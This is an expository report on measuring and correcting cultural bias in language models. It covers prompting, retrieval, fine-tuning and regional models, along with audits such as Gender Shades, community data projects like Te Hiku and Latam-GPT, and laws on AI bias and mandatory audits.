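Cultural prompting, or telling a model which country to answer for, takes almost no effort, but it can only draw on what the model has already learned.

In an influential early test, Tao and colleagues repeated their ten survey questions on the same GPT models, this time telling each model that it was an average person born and living in a particular place. For GPT-4o, the average distance from the survey answers fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the fit improved for 71% of the 107 places. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43, about the same as the average distance when no place was named. The distances for Switzerland and Taiwan also rose. A developer who added the user's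 country to every prompt would have gained nothing, or made the fit worse, in 29% of places.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested six global models and six "Indic" models built for Indian users. Telling the global models to answer as an average person in India moved them about 20% closer to India on the same map, while the Indic models moved 6% closer. On questions about customs, the prompt narrowed the average gap between American and Indian scores from 16.1 to 14.4 points, but scores fell for both countries. Khan and colleagues also found that prompted models stayed far from national survey averages. In DiSCo, naming a location helped users in northern Nigeria least.

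A prompt can also change what a model writes about without changing its perspective. Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indians to write short pieces about food, festivals and public figures, most of them with suggestions from a model. When the prompt identified the user as Indian, all the first suggestions from the Indic model Sarvam-M named something Indian, but its descriptions still read like a travel brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

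Even if cultural prompting worked everywhere, users should not have to declare a nationality to get good service. An American can ask for advice without mentioning America, while a Nigerian would have to mention Nigeria every time, and might not realise that the answer depended on it. Some people have good reason to hide where they live, such as a gay man asking about his relationship in a country that could imprison him. Nationality is often a poor guide to what someone needs. A Kenyan student in Berlin may want German advice about a lease and Kenyan advice about a wedding. A business that serves one country can put the country in its system prompt, which spares users the trouble but treats migrants as if they had grown up there.

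A better prompt would tell the model to ask about the circumstances that matter. For the eldest child deciding whether to work abroad, these include how much help the parents need, who else could provide it and what the family expects. The same questions would suit a family in Ohio or Java. If the answer depends on a country's laws, the model can ask which country and explain why that matters.

### Giving one model several roles

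Another approach is to have the model answer from several cultural perspectives at once. *WorldView-Bench* (Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues, 2026) contains 175 open questions, such as whether individual expression should take priority over society's expectations. GPT-4o sorted the cultural references in each model's answers into eight categories: Western, Eastern, Islamic, South Asian, Latin American, African, Indigenous and "Others". The score is the entropy of the categories' shares, scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal shares.

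Eight models averaged 0.13 with an ordinary prompt and 0.26 when the prompt asked them to respect many traditions and ways of knowing. The researchers then gave copies of GPT-4o separate cultural roles and had another copy combine their answers. This system scored 0.94.

The score measures balance as well as variety, so a model that mentioned all eight categories but made 90% of its references to the West would score only about 0.25. But it measures the balance of mentions, not of arguments, so one passing reference to each category would score a perfect 1. A careful answer for a Javanese family that drew only on Javanese customs would score 0. "Others" also includes references with no cultural content, so an answer in neutral terms can score as badly as a narrowly Western one.

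The 0.94 is less impressive than it looks because the researchers assigned roles for the same cultures that the scorer counted, and they instructed the Islamic role to cite the Quran and Islamic scholars in ethical discussions. They also compared GPT-4o alone with an average of eight models, even though GPT-4o already had the third-highest score with the ordinary prompt. Nobody checked whether the roles described their cultures accurately. The method also needs several model calls for each answer, which would be hard to justify for routine questions. It could still help an advice product find reasonable views that a single answer would omit, provided local readers check them.

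### Looking up local information

With retrieval, software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The developer can update the documents without retraining the model, so retrieval suits facts such as the current rules on Chinese social insurance. It does little to change a model's tendency to rank a career above a duty to parents.

In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote from local sources in 11 languages. Web search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and a small Doubao model by 4 to 5 percentage points but did not change DeepSeek-V3.2's score of 18.5%. The researchers attribute the limited gains to poorly indexed local websites and to models that fail to use the evidence they receive. In a separate comparison, search raised the score from 21.1 to 25.9, translating the questions into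 English raised it to 25.5, and doing both raised it to 25.8. Part of the difficulty may therefore be the models' weaker grasp of the local language.

These figures probably understate what retrieval can do for everyday questions. The researchers revised or replaced some questions that models answered easily, and tried only one search system. Their audit found direct English evidence for 43 of the 913 non-English questions. Documents chosen by local librarians or public offices might work better than a general web search.

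Deciding when to search is also difficult. Most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. A product that searches only when the model reports low confidence would miss many of these errors, so it should instead search whenever someone asks about certain subjects, such as local law or benefits.

### Fine-tuning on cultural examples

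Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so users don't have to write a special prompt. Sahu and colleagues compared two ways of using their cultural tags in a model with 3.35 billion parameters. Both used a fine-tuning dataset of 3.1 million items, which the researchers made by translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages.

In the first experiment, the researchers took a finished model and trained it further on only the items tagged as cultural, about 15% of the total. Its score on NormAd, the test of social norms, rose by 0.2 points. Its mathematics score fell by 5.0 points and its general knowledge score by 1.6, probably because the extra training contained so little of either.

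In the second, they fine-tuned a base model on the full dataset, with labels giving each item's cultural category, subject, task and place. The labels appeared at the end of the prompt and the start of the answer. The researchers removed some at random, including all the labels on half the prompts, so that the model would learn to work without them. Training with labels scored 8.0 points higher on NormAd and 6.0 higher on the stereotype test BBQ than the same training without them. Mathematics scores did not change, and the score on BLEnD, the test of daily life, fell by 1.0 point.

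The second method seems clearly better in only some of the ways the researchers ran NormAd. The table shows the change in points for each method.

| How the model answered NormAd | Training on cultural items only | Adding labels to all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Several languages, answering directly | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| Several languages, reasoning first | +0.4 | −3.9 |
| English, answering directly | +3.4 | +2.8 |
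| English, reasoning first | +1.2 | −3.7 |

The main result comes from the first row, which is the best setting for the labels and the worst for the cultural items. When the model reasoned before answering, the labels made the results worse. Each figure comes from a single training run of a small model, so some differences may be chance. Because the labels covered subject, task and place as well as culture, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

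The gains also varied by region. In the setting where labels added an average of 8.0 points, scenes from the Asia-Pacific region gained 11.4 and those from Africa gained 5.1, the least of any region. Africa already had the lowest score, so the gap between the best and worst regions widened from 10.8 to 13.0 points.

### Survey answers or stories

The kind of training example also matters. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared training on World Values Survey answers with training on Wikipedia articles and NormAd's short scenes. For each of ten cultures, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model or remove. Training an adapter takes much less computation than training a whole model, but the product needs a way to select the right one, which brings back the problem of asking for a nationality.

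They tested how well every adapter recognised text that people in each culture find offensive. For each culture, they then calculated a distinctiveness score by dividing the result of the culture's own adapter by the best result among the ten. If the Korean adapter scored 30 on Korean text and the best adapter, the Greek one, scored 40, Korea's distinctiveness score would be 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The table gives the average over the ten cultures.

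| Training data | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey answers and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey answers and NormAd scenes | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that narratives consistently make the adapters more distinct. Their figures support this only for survey answers combined with NormAd scenes, and even then the gain was large only for Llama. Adding Wikipedia to that mixture reversed the gain in all three models.

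After training on survey answers alone, Llama's score for recognising offensive text was slightly below the 30.0 it had reached with a prompt and no training. The share of unusable replies fell from 21% to 11%, so the training seems to have taught the model to answer in the required format more than it taught cultural judgement. This is plausible, since a model can learn that a country gives religion 8 out of 10 without learning how to respond to a joke about a priest. A scene describing a person, an action and a local reaction is closer to the task than a survey answer is.

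Adapters that had each learned a different caricature could also score well on distinctiveness, so a high score does not show that they are accurate. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) uses more realistic examples, training on social conversations that models act out, and reports a closer match with cultural values. Since models wrote the conversations, local readers should check them for stereotypes before anyone trains on them.

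If the fault lies in the preference data, the developer needs new pairs of answers that differ in the assumption at issue, such as one that treats the move abroad as the eldest child's choice and one that treats it as the family's. Bhatia and colleagues' experiments suggest that pairs whose answers express nearly identical values would change the model little. The main cost is paying people to compare the answers. At two minutes each, 10,000 comparisons would take about 330 hours, or roughly $9,000 to $30,000 at the rates paid for Community Alignment. Training on these pairs could also lead the model to adopt the majority's preference as its answer for everyone, so the developer should keep each group's choices separate and reward answers that several groups accept.

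### New pretraining data and regional models

When a model has seen too little about a place, the most direct remedy is to add pretraining text about it. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a newer version of the test built from local exams, suggests that more capable models still need this text. All four leading closed models it tested beat every open-weight model in local languages. But they scored 14.5 points lower on knowledge found mainly in local sources than on widely documented regional facts, and the open-weight models had almost the same gap.

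Regional models, which governments and local companies often fund to serve their own populations, are a natural test of this remedy, and the results from India are discouraging. When the prompt named no country, all six Indic models were further from the Indian public on the ten-question map than the American public was. On 94 questions that Indians and Americans tend to answer differently, none of the 11 models tested leaned significantly towards India.

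However, matching Indian opinion more closely would not always improve a model. On one of these questions, 30% of Indians called military rule a very good way to govern, while Sarvam-M assigned a 98% probability to "very bad". This scores as poor alignment with India on the test, but few people would want a developer to correct it.

Questions about customs are a fairer test, especially where Agarwal and colleagues compared an Indic model with the global model it came from. Sarvam-M scored 79% on 46 Indian questions from CulturalBench and its Mistral base model scored 81%, a difference of about one question. On 29 Indian scenes from NormAd, Sarvam-M scored 35%, down from the base model's 61%. It scored 4 points higher than the base model on American scenes, so it had not simply lost the ability to answer in the required format. Two of the other three models with a known base did worse than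 that base on the Indian CulturalBench questions.

The researchers attribute this to the developers mostly fine-tuning global models on small or translated datasets. That would help explain why Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue to a participant writing about India's Independence Day. The models had at most 24 billion parameters and are now old, so the results are evidence against a cheap method of building regional models, not against regional models in general.

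Models pretrained on more local text seem to do better on knowledge questions. On MSQA's Chinese questions, one of ByteDance's Doubao models scored 55.7, behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro at 56.8 and ahead of GPT-5.5 at 44.5, but it scored only 27.6 in Japanese. ByteDance helped to build the test, though its own models were among those used to find questions that were too easy. In French, a small French-oriented model answered 11 of 84 questions correctly (13.1%), compared with 3 (3.6%) for a general model of the same size.

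*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested about 80 models in 13 languages other than English. It measured how much worse each model did in the local language than in English. This gap was nearly always smaller on questions about local culture than on general questions, which suggests that models often have local knowledge that their weak command of the language hides. The effect was larger for Chinese, Arabic and French when the model came from a matching region. The measure compares each model with itself, so it can't show that regional models know more in total. The results suggest that ordinary language training may improve cultural answers even without new cultural facts.

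Local pretraining has not shown the same benefit for values. Krutrim-2, which an Indian company appears to have pretrained from scratch, still leaned towards American opinion, much as the Chinese models in Haslett and colleagues' study did. A developer who wants different advice will probably have to change the later training as well.

### An acceptance test

Before releasing a corrected model, the developer should set pass marks for five checks and then compare the new model with the old one on each. Suppose an audit found that an advice model's answers showed too little knowledge of daily life in Nigeria, and the developer fine-tuned it on new Nigerian examples.

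| Check | Measure | Old model | New model | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen items | 200 new questions about daily life in Nigeria | 48% | 56% | A gain too large to be chance | Pass |
| Unrelated task | Advice that Nigerian readers find suitable | 55% | 57% | No fall | Pass |
| Worst-served group | Lowest score among 12 groups | 41% (northern Nigeria) | 36% (Assam) | No fall | Fail |
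| Stereotyping | Guesses that match a stereotype, when the right answer is "unknown" | 6% | 6% | No rise | Pass |
| General ability | Mathematics, coding and reading | 80% | 79% | A fall of at most 1 point | Pass |

The unseen items must come from people who did not write the training examples. For instance, NormAd can't serve as the final test for a model trained on its scenes. The developer should also count how many answers changed. If, on a 200-question test, the new model corrected 30 of the old one's errors but missed 14 questions the old one got right, the net gain is 16 questions, or 8 points. The standard error is about √(30 + 14) ÷ 200, or 3.3 points, so the true gain is probably between 1 and 15 points.

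The unrelated task shows whether the correction extends beyond the kind of example used in training. Here the developer trained the model on facts and tested it on advice. The prompts should not name a country, since the aim is to help people who don't mention one. If users can switch reasoning on and off, the developer should test both settings, because the labels in Sahu and colleagues' experiment helped in one setting and hurt in the other.

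Cultural training can encourage stereotypes by teaching a model what people in a group usually do. The developer can expand the standard tests with cases in which a person departs from the custom, such as an Indian user who says she doesn't celebrate Diwali, and check that the model's replies don't assume she does.

In this example, four checks passed and the average across all 12 groups may well have risen, but people in Assam now get worse answers than any group did before. The developer should first test Assam again with new questions, in case the low score was due to chance. If the fall is real, the developer should keep the old model in use while adding examples from Assam, retraining, and repeating all five checks with new items.

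## Turning findings into institutional change

A corrected model can pass every acceptance check even if the same people still control it. Suppose a developer raises the model's score on daily life in Nigeria from 48% to 56%. It could do this by copying Nigerian web pages without asking anyone, or by paying a Nigerian organisation to write examples under a licence that lets the organisation refuse further uses. The score would be the same, but in the first case the developer owns the data, pays no Nigerians and decides alone what counts as a right answer, and nobody in Nigeria can keep the data out of its next product.

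Better answers in languages other than English would be worth having. In Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), an online survey of 81 people from over 22 countries, 89.5% of those whose main language wasn't English switched to another language when using AI, mostly because they expected better answers. People who can't write English can't switch to it. Half the respondents worked in technology or engineering and most were fluent in English, so the figure is weak evidence about the general public.

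Cohere also argues that poor service perpetuates itself, because people who get bad answers stop using the product and the developer then receives less data from them. A higher score could break this cycle, but the new data would normally go to the developer too.

### When naming companies changed their products

The best evidence that a public audit can make companies act comes from face analysis. Gender Shades, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested programs that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. The photographs showed members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. The auditors sent the companies the results without company names in December 2017, then published them with the names in February 2018.

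Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups, including darker-skinned women.

| | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
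| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests that naming the companies made a difference, but nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. The named companies may also have been working on new versions before the audit.

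IBM's own figures are a good argument for outside testing. When IBM replicated the audit, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only results with a confidence score of at least 99%. To reduce bias, the company later built a more varied collection of faces from Flickr photographs, without the consent of the people in them.

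Naming companies may work less well for language models. Each photograph in Gender Shades had one accepted label, so the companies could hardly dispute what counted as an error. A company whose model advises people to put a career above a duty to parents can reply that the advice is good. The face-analysis companies also sold similar products and risked losing customers to one another, whereas few people choose a chatbot for its knowledge of cultural details such as what Ethiopians eat for breakfast. Commercial pressure is strongest where there are many customers. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) mentions that India is ChatGPT's second-largest market when explaining why the company started its cultural tests there.

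It is hard to find a case in which an outside cultural audit changed a language model. Alexander and colleagues, writing in late 2026, still use face analysis as their example of a public audit that improved a product. The closest case is probably Fanar, whose developers rewrote their filtering rules after looking at real Arabic text, but they were checking their own work. OpenAI reports that its models have improved on IndQA, its test of Indian culture, but does not link the improvement to any particular finding.

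### Following one finding to a remedy

An audit finding is more likely to lead to change if someone has already agreed to act on it. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) found that language models are more accurate about the culture of Spain than about that of Latin America. In a hypothetical example of this gap, Peru's social ministry has bought a chatbot to answer questions about benefits and daily life, and an auditor finds that it correctly answers 78% of 400 questions about Spain but only 60% of 400 about Peru.

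| Step | What the parties write down |
|---|---|
| Owner | The developer's head of post-training must fix the fault, and the ministry's contract manager must check the fix |
| Deadline | A written reply in 30 days and a corrected model in 120 |
| Budget | $36,000 for local work, paid by the developer on top of its staff and computing costs |
| Repeat audit | 400 new questions from different writers, with a pass mark of 70% for Peru and no fall for any other group |
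| If the model fails | The ministry keeps back a tenth of the fee and sends benefit questions to its own staff |
| Remedy for users | Anyone who missed a benefit because of a wrong answer can apply again after the usual deadline |

The budget pays for 1,500 example answers. At half an hour each, writing them takes 750 hours, and a second reader needs another 250. Writing the new test questions and collecting local answers to them takes about 200 hours. The total is about 1,200 hours, or $36,000 at $30 an hour. If a diagnosis had traced the fault to pretraining instead, a different person would own the fix, and the budget would be far larger.

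Suppose the repeat audit gives 68% for Peru, a gain of eight points. The gain is probably real, but the model has still failed, and the parties have already agreed what happens next. Without that agreement, the developer would be tempted to publish the gain and do nothing more.

The last row is easy to forget. Correcting the model helps people who ask later, but not those who have already lost money. The ministry therefore needs to keep a record of past answers for a limited time, with strict rules about who may read it.

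All of this depends on the ministry's power as a customer. A university researcher with the same finding has no fee to withhold, but she can name the company, offer the finding to customers or a regulator, and promise to repeat the test on a fixed date. If she also states who is harmed, as Bhandari recommends, those people or their lawyers can more easily take up the case.

### Who gets the money and the data

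Several projects try to shift resources as well as scores. They differ most in what happens to the data once it exists.

Masakhane, which began as a network of researchers working on African languages, now gives grants through its African Languages Hub in Kenya. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative* (2026) lists Google's charity, the Gates Foundation and British and Canadian public bodies as backers of a call for datasets in 50 languages. A later programme, LINGUA Africa, offered each project up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits, according to iAfrica. More than 800 applied, and Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that the Hub chose 26. Even if every winner received the maximum, the cash would total $6.5 million for a continent with more than 2,000 languages. The Hub announced the winners only in August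 2026, so it is too early to judge their work.

The Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement Successful Applicants* says the programme supports "open language resources". Its partners include Microsoft and Google, which both sell language models that could learn from whatever the grantees release. African researchers get paid work and choose the projects, which is a real change, but the companies may gain more from the data than they contributed. In *Reframing Impact*, the Hub's director, Chair (2026), writes that communities now have a say in governance but may miss meetings because they can't get a visa or afford the flight.

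For Aya, Cohere's research lab coordinated about 3,000 volunteers, who helped produce some 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages. The lab released the dataset in 2024 under a licence that permits commercial use, but later released its Aya Expanse models under a non-commercial licence. A rival can therefore sell products trained on the volunteers' work, while the volunteers need Cohere's permission to sell a service built on those models. The dataset remains useful to researchers, including those auditing cultural content.

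Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, keeps much tighter control. RNZ (2024), the national public broadcaster, reports that it has existed since 1990 and that five iwi, or tribes, own it collectively. The government is funding its seven-year Papa Reo project, which builds language tools that other small Indigenous communities could use. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Papa Reo as the only project in the national data science programme not led by a university.

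Te Hiku trains its models only on material that people contributed with full consent, including about 1,000 hours of recorded Māori speech, and contributors keep ownership. Its *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance, as The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* explains. Outside partners must also accept the licence, according to ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Te Hiku's main product, a speech recogniser, transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, relays a report that it outperformed attempts by large technology companies. The recogniser is evidence that a community can build a good speech tool on its own terms. Nobody has shown that the same method could supply the trillions of words that a general chatbot learns from.

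SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, is a state project. Singapore announced S$70 million for a national language model programme in 2023, and AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, develops the models and releases them openly. It built the first versions from scratch, while later ones adapt models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Bhandari also describes SEA-HELM, a regional test suite that native speakers helped to build. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) attributes SEA-LION's success to ample resources and centralised governance. That centralisation also means that Singapore, one of the region's richest and smallest countries, makes the final decisions about models meant for hundreds of millions of people elsewhere.

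Latam-GPT has the opposite problem, with broad participation but little money. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates more than 60 institutions. De Santos Pascual's *What is Latam-GPT* (2026) puts the funding at $550,000, mainly from the region's development bank. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* gives figures that add up to the same total but attributes $300,000 of it to CENIA. The team trained the first version on Amazon's cloud, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1. Access Partnership's *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model* (2026) asks who will maintain the model and how the partners will decide on updates.

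The project released the model's weights in June 2026 without test results. Araujo tested the model for *Local Knowledge at a Price* (2026) and found that it scored slightly higher than Llama on knowledge of Latin America but much lower on general ability. He argues that newer models will soon overtake this one, but that the project's collection of regional text and test questions will last longer.

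Support may not last either. The science minister who presented Latam-GPT in February 2026 had left office by November, when his successor signed an agreement with OpenAI to bring AI into Chile's public administration and help local startups. A government can sensibly use both, but civil servants who learn to work with ChatGPT have less reason to build on Latam-GPT. Latin American governments' AI strategies are also advancing faster than their funding, according to a regional index released in October (Corvalán, 2026, *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*).

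### Extraction, surveillance and who speaks for whom

Araujo wants Latin American data to be so widely available that every model learns from it, while Te Hiku wants the power to refuse such use of its data. Both are trying to stop foreign companies from deciding how a culture appears in AI, but they disagree about whether the greater danger is being left out of the models or losing control of the data.

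Open data reaches more users at less cost. A Peruvian who uses ChatGPT gains nothing from a Peruvian dataset that OpenAI isn't allowed to use. But an open release can't be undone, and the people who supplied the material are paid at most once. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, a scholarly article about Te Hiku, attributes Indigenous communities' caution to the long history of others taking their knowledge without consent, payment or recognition. Individual consent may not be enough. A Māori critic quoted in The Spinoff regards information about a family or tribe as inherently collective, so one member can't sign away the rights to it.

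The choice between open release and a restricted licence like Te Hiku's should probably depend on the material. Sharing recipes and bus routes openly does little harm. Recordings of elders and ceremonial knowledge could do harm if misused, so a restricted licence suits them better. In either case the developer should pay for the work of writing, recording and checking, since a company that pays its engineers has no good reason to expect a Hausa speaker's expertise for free.

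Refusal also costs money. Telkom University's *Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) describes a Māori voice model whose developer, Keegan, is discussing guardianship of the model with three iwi instead of releasing it publicly. A Wellington company has donated hosting and computing power for one year. After that, the guardians will need other support to keep using the model.

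Better service can also make surveillance easier. A good speech recogniser could let a police force search recordings in a minority language that it can't search today, much as more accurate face analysis could help it identify darker-skinned protesters. Te Hiku's licence forbids this use, but a licence binds only those who accept it, and a small broadcaster would struggle to detect a breach abroad. Some communities may reasonably choose to remain hard for machines to understand, and an auditor who records every performance gap as a fault would miss that choice.

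National projects can repeat at home the exclusion they object to abroad. Latam-GPT works mainly in Spanish and Portuguese, with Indigenous languages planned for later, and the head of CENIA told Brookings that meaningful representation of the region's diversity will probably take at least a decade. *La Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking of models in Spanish and related languages, also did not yet include Latin America's Indigenous languages, and its developers estimated that less than a quarter of its Spanish datasets came from Latin America. A model could therefore score well on it without serving Quechua speakers in Peru any better.

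These projects are incomplete, but it would be unfair to reject them for that, since the commercial models they compete with often do worse on local knowledge and give outsiders less say. A funder can ask for separate minority-language budgets controlled by the speakers, and can ask for results in each language. Minority representatives also need the right to block a release that uses their data, because if they can only advise, the ministry or the research centre still decides.

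### What developers publish

IndQA is one of the more detailed cultural tests that a leading developer has described. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts, including journalists, poets and a chess grandmaster, who wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages on ten subjects. For each question, the experts listed criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid and gave each criterion a number of points. A model judge checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the share of available points earned. An answer that meets criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points but misses one worth 10 scores 10 out of 20, or 50%.

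The experts wrote the questions in Indian languages, which avoids the problem of translated exams. OpenAI then kept only those that most of its strongest models had failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for scores to improve, but it makes the test a poor estimate of how often users get bad answers. It may also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against rivals, as the company acknowledges. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across languages, because each language has different questions.

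OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how often the model judge agreed with the experts. It also doesn't state what the experts earned or whether they may object to later uses of their work, and it doesn't commit the company to any action if a model scores badly in a language. The experts shaped the questions and the marking, so they had more influence than the labellers in most audits, but OpenAI chose the subjects, ran the test and decided what to publish.

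Anthropic has published a comparison of one of its models with international surveys, and Cohere has published a survey of users, but neither is a regular report on the models now on sale. Developers of the leading closed models also don't release the records an outsider would need to trace a fault. They have some good reasons, since the data mixture is commercially valuable and raters are entitled to privacy. But these reasons don't justify withholding cultural test scores for each new model, by language and group, including scores that fell from the previous model.

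### What the law requires

Laws on AI bias mostly apply to particular uses, as Alexander and colleagues point out, while a cultural default can affect any conversation.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams, to check their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also consider the place and setting in which people will use the system. An interview scorer that marks down Indian English could violate Article 10, while a chatbot that gives individualist family advice would normally fall outside it. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so anyone relying on Article 10 should check which date applies to the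 system.

A separate rule covers general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, developers who release a new one in the EU have had to publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission's template covers the main sources, the websites that supplied the most text and a general description of the languages. An auditor could use this to find that a few state outlets dominate the text in a small language. The template doesn't require the share of each language or a record of what each filter removed, and a developer whose data is very unbalanced can still comply fully.

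The United States approaches bias through federal purchasing. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Guidance issued that December requires agencies to put these principles into their contracts. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This rule therefore seems to exempt a default that nobody chose, but it might prohibit a deliberate correction to that default. A developer who trains a model to give more weight to family duty would be wise to document the change openly. The order allows developers to show compliance by disclosing system prompts and test results. These disclosures would help cultural auditors if agencies made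 them public.

In late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator directly tested four models for cultural bias: Claude, Llama, Aya and SEA-LION. It brought together people from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in English and in their own languages. Local people decided what counted as offensive, which is rare in official testing. But the exercise was voluntary, and no developer had to change a model in response to the findings.

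New York City comes closer to a compulsory audit with Local Law 144, which requires audits of certain hiring tools and a report comparing selection rates across groups. If a tool selects 30% of Asian applicants and 50% of the group with the highest selection rate, the ratio is 0.6, below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold that federal guidelines use as a warning sign. But broad racial categories can hide cultural bias. If a tool marks down people educated in India but favours Asian Americans, the two effects could cancel out in the overall selection rate for Asian applicants.

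### Should outside audits be mandatory?

Companies that test their own models have too much discretion. IBM's two error figures differed nearly fivefold because of one choice about which results to count, and a survey of cultural values involves many more such choices. Outsiders who test a closed model without the company's help can measure its behaviour but seldom find the cause. A law could give them access to the data and require the company to reply. It would also protect small groups, who bring in too little revenue for a company to act voluntarily.

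The main objection to legally requiring models to match the national culture is that the state could also define that culture, and developers would have a legal reason to obey. Results from current tests are also too unstable to serve as a legal threshold. Companies would learn to pass the official test, and auditors who depend on them for work might help them do it.

The cost of an audit is a serious objection for the projects most likely to improve local service, but less so for the largest developers. A $100,000 audit would have taken nearly a fifth of Latam-GPT's reported budget but would be a negligible expense for OpenAI.

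These objections apply more to a compulsory cultural score than to compulsory audits. A law could require the largest developers to admit independent auditors, publish results by language and group, and respond to each finding by a deadline, without prescribing what a model should say about family or God. Where a model helps decide who gets a job or a benefit, the law can also limit how much its error rates differ between groups, because discrimination law already supplies a standard. The regulator should choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, so that no company can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. Affected groups should be able to request an audit, and to refuse one that would require them to hand over data they want to keep.
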